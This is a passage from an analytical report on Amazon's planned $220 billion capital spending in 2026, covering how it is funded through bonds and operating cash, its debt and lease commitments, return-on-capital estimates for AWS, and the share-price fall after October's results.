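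Free cash flow recovered quickly in the earlier episode, reaching $47.7 billion over the twelve months to September 2024, helped by higher operating cash flow and a pause in warehouse building. A similar pause is unlikely soon, because Amazon expects capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027, as 鲍 reports. Even if spending stayed at $220 billion, operating cash flow would have to grow 31% for free cash flow to break even, slightly more than it grew in the past year.

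## The $220 billion capital spending plan and how it is paid for

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on data centers, servers, warehouses and other long-lived assets in 2026, 71% more than in 2025. Cash from its operations should cover about four-fifths of that. Amazon has been paying for the rest mostly by selling bonds, which have also funded its stakes in other AI companies. It can afford the debt, but it now owes more than it holds in cash and securities, and it expects to spend even more in 2027.

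### From $128 billion to $220 billion

Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was $128.3 billion, after subtracting sale proceeds and incentives. In February 2026, it forecast about $200 billion for the year, citing strong demand and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites.

That figure was for the whole company, though journalists often describe the plan more narrowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, calls it a $200 billion AI infrastructure push, and CRN attributes the later $220 billion to AWS alone. According to 鲍, most but not all of the money is for AWS.

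Amazon raised its capital spending forecast to $220 billion in July. In *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, D'Innocenzio (2026) reports that Jassy gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. In *Amazon postQ*, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) instead attribute the higher spending to continued investment in data centers, servers and networking equipment. The two explanations overlap because servers contain memory, but more servers would give AWS more capacity to rent out, while higher memory prices only make the same servers more expensive.

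Amazon had already spent $96.3 billion by the end of June, so the new forecast raised its second-half budget from about $104 billion to $124 billion. For memory prices alone to explain that increase, they would have had to nearly triple if memory made up a tenth of the original second-half budget, or nearly double if it made up a fifth. Some of the $20 billion may therefore have been for extra equipment or for costs Amazon had already paid. Its second-quarter purchases were 9.1% above analysts' forecasts, according to Sapariya and colleagues.

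In October, Amazon kept the forecast at about $220 billion, and Jassy said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. That could mean only keeping up the pace budgeted for the second half of 2026, which is equivalent to $247 billion a year and would raise annual spending by 12%. Another 71% increase, like the one in 2026, would bring 2027 spending to $377 billion.

### What the plan leaves for the fourth quarter

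Amazon's third-quarter capital spending was $77.3 billion, or $75.9 billion after subtracting sale proceeds and incentives. The annual forecast almost certainly uses the net measure, because the $128 billion that D'Innocenzio gives for 2025 matches Amazon's net purchases that year. Its gross purchases were $131.8 billion.

| 2026 | Purchases | Sale proceeds and incentives | Net purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
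| First quarter | $44.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $43.2 billion |
| Second quarter | $54.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $77.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $75.9 billion |
| January to September | $175.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $172.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter, if the year's total is $220 billion | – | – | $47.8 billion |

Fourth-quarter spending would be 37% lower than in the third quarter, though 24% higher than a year earlier. Amazon spent more in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, so the drop isn't seasonal. Analysts had expected a steadier pace. Their forecast of $58.7 billion for the third quarter would have left about $65 billion for the fourth.

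The most likely explanation is the timing of payments. Jassy's forecast is for "cash CapEx", which counts equipment when Amazon pays for it, not when it arrives. In the first half of 2026, Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by $20.6 billion. Adding that increase to what Amazon paid gives about $53 billion of new assets in the first quarter and $64 billion in the second. If Amazon received $70 billion of new assets in the third quarter, about $6 billion of its $75.9 billion in payments went toward earlier deliveries.

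The same delay could make Amazon appear to invest less in the fourth quarter than it does. If it receives $64 billion of equipment and pays $48 billion, its unpaid bills will grow by $16 billion, which it will pay in 2027. It could therefore meet its 2026 forecast without slowing construction.

Amazon could also exceed the forecast. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total would be $248 billion. An overrun that large is unlikely, because Amazon repeated its forecast four weeks into the fourth quarter. But "about $220 billion" leaves room for a few billion more.

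### What the money buys

Amazon has not broken down the $220 billion by type of asset. If a fifth went to warehouses, robots, satellites and everything else outside AWS, AWS would get $176 billion, about as much as its likely sales for all of 2026.

Amazon's spending on AWS goes toward land, buildings, electrical equipment, cooling systems, networking gear and servers. The AI servers use either Nvidia's chips or Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon pays other companies to manufacture Trainium, but not another chip designer's profit margin. Jassy told analysts that owning the design made the chips cheaper for Amazon to use, CRN reports. Amazon is still exposed to high memory prices with Trainium, because AI chips need a lot of fast memory whoever designs them.

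Local opposition adds a smaller cost. In October, Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years for education, job training, water, energy and other projects in places where it operates data centers, according to D'Innocenzio. The annual amount is about 0.1% of the capital spending plan. A delayed building permit could easily cost more, since Amazon can't earn revenue from servers until it has a building for them.

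Outside AWS, the best-documented project is Amazon Leo, a satellite network for internet access. Amazon had nearly 400 satellites in orbit by July, enough to begin service in 2026. The $220 billion also covers robots and warehouses. These projects would be large at most other companies, but spending $10 billion on one of them would take up less than 5% of Amazon's plan.

#### Owning and renting

Amazon could spend less up front by renting more computing capacity from neoclouds, but Jassy argues that this would be a bad deal. He told analysts that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it uses neoclouds than when it leases data centers long term. AWS's margin was 38.6% in the third quarter, so a drop that large would leave it with less than four cents of operating profit per dollar of sales.

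Renting from a neocloud should normally cost more than buying over the life of the equipment, because the neocloud has to cover its chips, borrowing and staff before it makes a profit. The difference would depend on the contract, and Jassy has an interest in making rivals' methods look expensive. Amazon avoids the extra cost by buying the equipment itself, but it pays earlier and takes the risk that demand will fall.

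### Why Amazon pays years before it earns revenue

A data center costs money long before it can serve a customer. The company has to buy land, secure a power connection, construct the building, and install cooling and electrical equipment before it can install, connect and test the servers. Customers usually start paying only when the servers are running.

Fast growth makes this delay much more expensive. Suppose buildings take two years to complete and AWS needs to open 40% more new capacity each year than the year before. The buildings it pays for in 2026 would open in 2028, when it would need almost twice as much new capacity as in 2026 (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Amazon would therefore spend about twice as much on buildings in 2026 as it would if they opened immediately.

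Servers take less time to install, so Amazon can wait longer before buying them, which gives it some protection if demand falls. It could stop ordering servers for an unfinished building and leave only the building idle, and the building will last much longer than the servers would. Chip orders are harder to postpone when chips are scarce, because a company that gives up its place in the queue may wait a long time for another.

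At AWS, the wait for revenue seems to come almost entirely before the equipment is ready, since customers take new capacity about as fast as Amazon installs it. Amazon has a longer wait for customers with Leo. It said in its shareholder letter that Delta Air Lines would begin using Leo with 500 planes in 2028, but it has to launch satellites well before then.

### Spending at rival companies

Herrera puts combined 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion, mostly for data centers. Amazon's planned $220 billion would be somewhat less than a third of that, and the other three would spend an average of at least $160 billion each.

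Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, according to D'Innocenzio. Amazon spent $77.3 billion, about 50% more, but AWS's revenue is also about 50% higher than Google Cloud's. Both companies spent roughly $1.70 on property and equipment for every dollar of cloud revenue. The ratio is crude, because Alphabet also needs computers for its search engine and Amazon also needs warehouses. Still, it suggests that Amazon's spending isn't unusually high for the size of its cloud business.

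Investors reacted badly to both Amazon's and Alphabet's results. Alphabet's shares fell sharply on October 29 after it reported slower growth than analysts had expected and a larger outflow of cash. Some of the concern about Amazon that evening was therefore about the whole industry.

The four companies compete for the same supplies, so each company's plans affect the others' costs. Amazon's $220 billion would probably buy more equipment if its rivals cut their spending.

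### Cash, bonds and stakes in AI companies

Amazon's operations produced $113.8 billion of cash from January to September, about two-thirds of what it spent on property and equipment. The fourth quarter normally brings in the most cash. If operating cash flow that quarter is 20% higher than a year earlier, the total for 2026 will be about $180 billion, or about $40 billion less than Amazon's planned capital spending.

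In the first half of the year, Amazon had an even larger use for the money from its bonds than AI data centers, the use that news reports usually cite.

| January to June 2026 | Cash received or spent |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | +$71.4 billion |
| Long-term borrowing, after repayments | +$64.2 billion |
| Net purchases of property and equipment | −$96.3 billion |
| Acquisitions and stakes in private companies | −$39.8 billion |
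| Bonds and other securities, purchases minus sales | −$7.4 billion |
| Leases and other items | −$1.4 billion |
| Change in cash | −$9.2 billion |

Amazon spent $24.9 billion more on property and equipment than its operations generated in cash. It spent another $39.8 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. The total, $64.7 billion, is almost exactly what Amazon borrowed. Without these deals, it would have needed less than half as much new debt.

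Data centers became the larger funding need in the third quarter, when Amazon spent $33.5 billion more on property and equipment than its operations generated in cash. The two bond sales reported that quarter totaled at least $31 billion.

#### The bond sales of 2026

Amazon has sold bonds in several currencies and, most recently, convertible bonds.

| When | Amount | What Amazon sold |
|---|---|---|
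| January to March | $53.4 billion | Long-term debt |
| April to June | $13.6 billion | Long-term debt, probably including a Canadian-dollar sale worth $10 billion |
| July | At least $25 billion | Bonds in eight parts |
| September | $5.8 billion | Its first bonds in British pounds |
| December | $13 billion | Convertible bonds |

The first-quarter figure comes from Amazon's April quarterly filing (Amazon, 2026). The C$14 billion sale in June was the largest ever in Canadian dollars (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*), beating the record Alphabet had set a month earlier. *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026) also describes large cloud companies borrowing more to pay for AI. Selling in several currencies lets these companies reach investors who might not buy dollar bonds, which probably helps them borrow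 this much without paying higher interest rates.

Buyers of convertible bonds normally accept a lower interest rate because they can exchange the bonds for shares if the share price rises enough. If they do, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. The effect would be small for Amazon, since $13 billion is about 0.5% of its market value. Amazon plans to use the money for general purposes, including debt repayment and AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026). Its total debt may therefore rise by less than $13 billion.

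#### How much debt Amazon has

Amazon's cash and marketable securities stayed at $123.0 billion over the first half of 2026, but its long-term debt almost doubled, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion.

If Amazon repaid little debt in the meantime, its bond sales in July and September would have raised long-term debt to about $160 billion by September 30. Cash and securities would have been about $120 billion, or less if it bought more private stakes. Amazon would then have had about $40 billion less in cash and securities than in long-term debt, compared with $57 billion more nine months earlier.

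That is a large change, but $160 billion is still slightly less than Amazon's operations produced in the previous twelve months. Much of the older debt also has low interest rates. The bonds Amazon sold in 2020 and 2021 cost it between 1.1% and 3.3% a year, according to the *Debt* note in its 2025 accounts. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note shows that Amazon owed $108.2 billion of principal and interest on long-term debt at the end of 2025, of which 68% was due after 2030.

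Amazon has so far earned almost as much interest as it has paid. In the second quarter of 2026, its interest expense was $1.31 billion, and it earned $1.30 billion of interest on its cash and securities. The gap will widen if debt keeps rising while cash stays flat. Assuming the bonds sold in July and September cost 5% a year, they would raise annual interest expense from about $5.3 billion to $6.8 billion. Amazon's operating income over the past twelve months was about 15 times the higher figure.

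Interest expense also leaves out some of the cost of borrowing for construction. Accounting rules require companies to treat some of the interest they pay while building a data center as part of its recorded cost. Amazon then deducts that interest from profit gradually, as depreciation.

#### Leases and other commitments

Leases are the other main way Amazon pays for buildings over time. Its long-term lease liabilities rose from $87.3 billion in December to $94.3 billion in June. Those liabilities exclude leases that have not started, which grew much faster, from $96.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $165 billion in Sean's later figure. Amazon will pay for these leases over many years. Of the $96.4 billion, only $5.8 billion was due in 2026, and $61.7 billion was due after 2030.

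Amazon can change a plan to buy servers more easily than it can get out of a lease. At the end of 2025, it had $84.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, of which only $19.9 billion was due in 2026. Even if all $19.9 billion had been for property and equipment, it would have covered less than a tenth of the year's planned capital spending. This suggests that Amazon was legally free to change most of the plan when the year began. In practice it had less freedom, because it had already promised much of the new capacity to customers.

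### Paying for 2027

Jassy told analysts that Amazon could fund its plan, according to 鲍, and the accounts support that for 2026. How much it has to borrow in 2027 depends on how much "meaningfully more" turns out to be and how fast operating cash flow grows. The table uses an assumed operating cash flow of $180 billion for 2026.

| Growth in operating cash flow in 2027 | Shortfall if Amazon spends $250 billion | Shortfall if Amazon spends $300 billion |
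|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in the past year | $18 billion | $68 billion |
| 15% | $43 billion | $93 billion |

Amazon may also need up to $15 billion for Anthropic, Herrera reports, and whatever remains of its $35 billion commitment to OpenAI. In the most expensive case in the table, with both commitments paid in full that year, it would have to find $143 billion. If it borrowed it all and repaid none of its existing debt, it would owe about $316 billion at the end of 2027, or roughly one and a half years of operating cash flow. Amazon could borrow less by selling some of its Anthropic shares, but it has said it will keep its stake.

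## Whether the spending will earn an adequate return

Amazon's spending on AWS should earn about 14% a year after tax if AWS grows 40% a year in 2027 and 2028 and keeps its current operating margin. That return would probably be adequate. If AWS grows 30% a year instead, the return falls to about 10%, and a drop in the price of computing could reduce it much further.

### Return on invested capital

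Return on invested capital (ROIC) compares a year's profit with the money a business has put into its assets:

**ROIC = operating income after tax ÷ average invested capital**

Invested capital here means the cost of buildings and equipment minus the depreciation recorded so far. A return is adequate if it exceeds what shareholders and lenders could earn on similarly risky investments. Nobody can observe that threshold directly, so the calculations below assume it is 10%. They also assume a tax rate of 21%.

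In February, Amazon (2026) announced plans to spend $200 billion in 2026 and said it anticipated "strong long-term return on invested capital", but it gave no figure. Gerut (2026) reports in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* that AWS's property and equipment grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first quarter. AWS had operating income of $14.2 billion that quarter, equivalent to $45 billion a year after tax, so its return on invested capital was roughly 22%. The return on assets in use was higher, because unfinished buildings count as capital but earn nothing. But the estimate leaves out leased buildings and other capital, so it overstates AWS's overall return.

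That 22% includes assets AWS bought before the AI boom. The return on the new spending depends on the extra profit it brings in. If AWS meets its growth forecast, its sales will rise from about $176 billion in 2026 to $344 billion in 2028. At its third-quarter margin of 38.6%, annual operating income would rise by about $65 billion, or $51 billion after tax. If AWS gets four-fifths of Amazon's capital spending, and Amazon spends $247 billion in 2027, the annual pace it budgeted for the second half of 2026, AWS would spend about $374 billion across 2026 and 2027. The extra $51 billion in annual profit would be 14% of that.

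The 14% is approximate. Some of the $374 billion will replace worn-out equipment, so the capital AWS adds will be smaller and the return on it higher. But AWS will need some of its 2028 spending to reach its 2028 sales, which lowers the return. The return drops to 11% if AWS's margin falls to 35%, to 10% if sales grow only 30% a year, and to 8% if both happen.

### A $100 billion example

A single purchase of servers shows which assumptions matter most.

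| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay | $100 billion, all for servers and networking equipment | Illustration |
| Revenue per dollar invested | 50 cents a year, or $50 billion in total | Illustration |
| Operating margin with a five-year life | 38.6% | AWS in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Running costs, including electricity, staff and the building | $10.7 billion a year | Revenue minus $19.3 billion of operating income and $20 billion of depreciation |
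| Useful life | Four, five or six years | Jassy's range is five to six; four is a pessimistic case |
| Timing | Servers earn money from the day Amazon pays for them and are worthless at the end | Simplification |
| Tax | 21% | American federal rate |

The servers' recorded value falls evenly from $100 billion to zero, so the average invested capital is $50 billion. Running costs are the same in every case.

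| | Four years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $25.0 billion | $20.0 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Operating income per year | $14.3 billion | $19.3 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Operating margin | 28.6% | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| ROIC | 23% | 30% | 36% |
| ROIC if prices are 20% lower | 7% | 15% | 20% |

ROIC is most sensitive to the price customers pay. Starting from the five-year case, a 20% lower price cuts ROIC from 30% to 15%, because costs stay the same and the $10 billion of lost revenue comes entirely out of profit. Servers that cost 20% more reduce ROIC to 20%, a 20% shorter life reduces it to 23%, and 20% higher running costs reduce it only to 27%. Prices could be 26% lower before ROIC fell below 10% if the servers last five years, but only 16% lower if they last four.

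Delays also reduce the return. Amazon typically pays for equipment and buildings 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, according to Jassy's April letter to shareholders. If the servers in the example sat idle for a year before their five years of use, ROIC would fall to 22%, about the same drop as if they wore out a year early.

The example's 30% is higher than AWS's estimated 22% partly because it leaves out idle time and treats the building as a yearly cost instead of an investment. The 30% is also an average over the servers' lives. Profit is the same each year while the servers' recorded value shrinks, so ROIC is 17% in the first year and over 150% in the last. A company whose equipment is mostly new, like AWS, will therefore show a lower ROIC than that equipment may eventually earn.

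Jassy's figures suggest a slightly lower return than the example. He told analysts in July that servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years to break even, according to the transcript that StatementDog published. The example's servers would take two and a half years. If Jassy counts cash after running costs, a payback of 2.9 years implies revenue of about 45 cents per dollar invested, an operating margin of 32% and an ROIC of 23%.

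### Jassy's case for the spending

In the April letter, Jassy argued that, for Amazon, AI is not over-hyped, is not a bubble, and will have appealing margins and return on invested capital. He relies on four main claims.

#### Customers have already committed to the capacity

Jassy wrote in April that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS was paying for in 2026. In July he said that most AI capacity now comes with contracts of at least five years, which is longer than the servers take to pay for themselves. Amazon also buys servers only a few months before it needs them.

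The main objection is circular financing, since some of the largest customers pay AWS partly with money that Amazon has invested in them. If Amazon buys $10 billion of an AI laboratory's shares and the laboratory spends all the money at AWS, AWS reports $3.9 billion of operating income at a 38.6% margin. Amazon records the shares as an asset, not an expense, so AWS's margin and ROIC are the same as if an unrelated customer had paid. In effect, though, Amazon has exchanged computing for shares.

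Whether that is a good trade depends on what the shares will be worth. Amazon's Anthropic stake has been an excellent investment so far, but the shares and the AWS contract could lose value at the same time. By Herrera's figures, Amazon has invested or promised $33 billion in Anthropic, equal to 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend at AWS.

In a severe case, Anthropic would rent all the servers in the $100 billion example, Amazon would supply 30% of the rent by buying Anthropic shares, and the shares would become worthless. If only the other $35 billion a year counted as revenue, ROIC would be 7%. Amazon would recover what it paid for the servers but earn less than the 10% threshold. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could rent the servers to someone else, though probably at a lower price, because the failure of such a large customer would leave a lot of computing capacity unused.

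Contracts also expose AWS to rising component costs because their prices are fixed for the full term, as Jassy told Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski in July. In the example, a 20% increase in server costs reduces the return by a third.

#### AI margins are improving quickly

JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth told Amazon's executives in July that many people assumed AI would have lower margins, at least in the near term. Jassy answered that AI margins were a little ahead of where margins on core services had been at the same stage. By October he was calling them "well ahead", CRN reports. AI margins are still below core margins, according to 东方财富网's summary of the October call.

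Amazon publishes neither its AI margins nor the early core margins that Jassy compares them with. Exceeding those early margins may also be easy. According to the shareholder letter, AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch, while its AI business reached over $15 billion after three years. A business about 260 times larger can spread its fixed costs over far more sales and should have better margins.

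AWS's total margin doesn't reveal its AI margin either, because the estimate depends heavily on the margin assumed for core services. In the second quarter, AI made up about 15% of AWS's sales, and AWS's margin was about 38% excluding a one-time gain on electricity contracts. If core services had a margin of 40%, AI's was about 27%. If they had 42%, AI's was about 15%, and if they had 45%, AI lost money.

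The change in AWS's margin over time is better evidence for Jassy's claim. Excluding the electricity gain, the margin rose 5.2 percentage points in the year to the second quarter, even though AI's share of sales was growing. That would have been difficult if AI were losing large amounts of money. Olsavsky attributed the rise to efficiency gains and better use of capacity. But Amazon has since bought servers at higher memory prices, and their cost will reduce profit gradually over the next five or six years.

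#### Owning costs less than renting

Most of AWS's capacity is in sites that Amazon owns or leases long-term. Jassy associates neoclouds with a 35-point drop in operating margin, which would cut the example's operating income from $19.3 billion to $1.8 billion.

However, operating margin leaves out the main advantage of renting from a neocloud, which is that the neocloud pays for the chips. If the cloud provider has only $5 billion of its own capital invested on average, $1.8 billion of operating income gives an ROIC of 28%, almost as high as the 30% from owning. The difference in returns is therefore much smaller than Jassy's 35-point difference in margin, even if that figure is correct. Owning still brings in far more total profit, so it is the better choice if customers keep using the equipment, but the owner has much more to lose if they leave.

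The argument for designing chips in-house is stronger, because a cheaper server raises profit and reduces the capital needed to earn it. If Trainium made the servers in the example 10% cheaper, the operating margin would rise by four points and ROIC from 30% to 37%. Jassy wrote in April that Trainium would eventually save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected it to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference, compared with using other companies' chips.

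Amazon won't keep all of that benefit, because it attracts customers to Trainium by offering them more computing per dollar. According to 东方财富网, it also can't make as many chips as it wants because its manufacturing allocation is limited.

#### Buildings last longer than chips

Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it can install servers, but Jassy expects to use the building for more than 30 years. That is long enough for five or six generations of servers, and the later ones should be more profitable because Amazon won't have to pay for the building again.

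Suppose the servers in the example need a $30 billion building. Depreciation over 30 years would be $1 billion a year, which the example's running costs could already include. If the building were useful for only one five-year generation of servers, depreciation would be $6 billion a year, and operating income would fall from $19.3 billion to $14.3 billion.

Later generations of servers are worth less than this suggests. New AI chips may need more power and cooling than the building can supply, so Amazon might have to refit it first. Their profits also arrive later, and at a 10% discount rate, a dollar of profit in 15 years is worth 24 cents today. The first ten years supply about 65% of the present value of a steady 30-year profit, so Jassy's argument depends mostly on the first two generations.

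Chips are riskier because they age quickly and their rental price could fall when supply catches up with demand. Jassy argues that AWS's long-term returns do not depend on scarcity, according to 鲍's translation of the October call. Rental prices for older Trainium chips have risen recently, but this happened during a shortage, so it doesn't show whether returns would hold up without one.

If the price in the example fell 10% each year after the first, average ROIC over five years would be 16% instead of 30%, and the servers would make only $2 billion in their last year. Fixed-price five-year contracts would prevent much of that loss. But customers paying far above the market rate would have a strong reason to renegotiate, and AWS would have to accept lower prices when the contracts ended.

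Jassy expects free cash flow to improve when revenue grows faster than capital spending, which he says "will happen at some point". In April, according to MarketBeat, management warned that spending was growing faster than revenue. If AWS grows 40% in 2027, it will grow faster than Amazon's capital spending unless the company spends more than $308 billion that year. Free cash flow could still be negative in 2027 because capital spending would already be so high.

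### The fall in Amazon's share price

Amazon's shares fell 4.3% on October 29 before the results came out. They fell another 7.2% in after-hours trading, to $226.15, according to Frazer. That left them 11% below the previous day's close. Alphabet fell 12.6% the same day, after its own results, according to share prices published alongside StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026).

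Alphabet's results may explain much of the first drop, but investors did not sell shares in every company that spends heavily on AI. Microsoft's shares barely changed and Meta's rose 2%. The after-hours fall alone cut Amazon's market value by about $200 billion, nearly as much as the company plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Frazer thinks investors were more worried about capital spending and free cash flow than impressed by AWS's growth. 东方财富网 links the fall in the shares to Amazon's plan to spend significantly more in 2027. Both explanations are plausible, but higher spending had not hurt the shares three months earlier. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 plan to $220 billion, above the $206.1 billion analysts had forecast, according to S&P Global (2026). Gerut reports that the shares rose more than 9% after hours, and Interactive Investor's *ii view* (2026) describes a 15% surge.

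The difference may be due to how far AWS's growth exceeded expectations. In July, Amazon reported AWS growth of 37%, when analysts had expected 31%. In October, it reported 39.3%, when they had expected 38.2%. Investors may accept higher spending when AWS grows much faster than they expected, and worry about it when growth is only slightly better. But Amazon's cash outflow was also much larger by October, and two quarters aren't enough to separate the two effects.

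Commentators were divided after the results. Jadeja (2026), in *Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter*, argued that the cash outflow had led investors to question whether Amazon's growth was sustainable. Frazer was more optimistic about demand and called the AI opportunity substantial, but wrote that returns needed to catch up with the investment. StockStory called the quarter weak but described Amazon's share price as fair compared with those of other large technology companies. It also set out the optimists' argument that Amazon could ease its spending and start to benefit from two decades of investment.

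That argument is hard to reconcile with Amazon's plans. In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked whether Amazon could slow its data center spending in 2027. Jassy pointed to the capacity that customers had already reserved and said Amazon would keep investing. Optimists therefore have to believe that the new spending will pay off.

The fall in the share price shows that investors valued Amazon less after the results, but not whether they expected lower profits or thought the same profits were riskier. After-hours prices are also less reliable than main-session prices because fewer people trade then. AI shares generally fell in early November, so Amazon's later share price is even weaker evidence about its own results.

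The price also can't show whether the investment will succeed. Jassy estimates that servers that go into service in early 2027 will break even in late 2029 and earn a return only after that.
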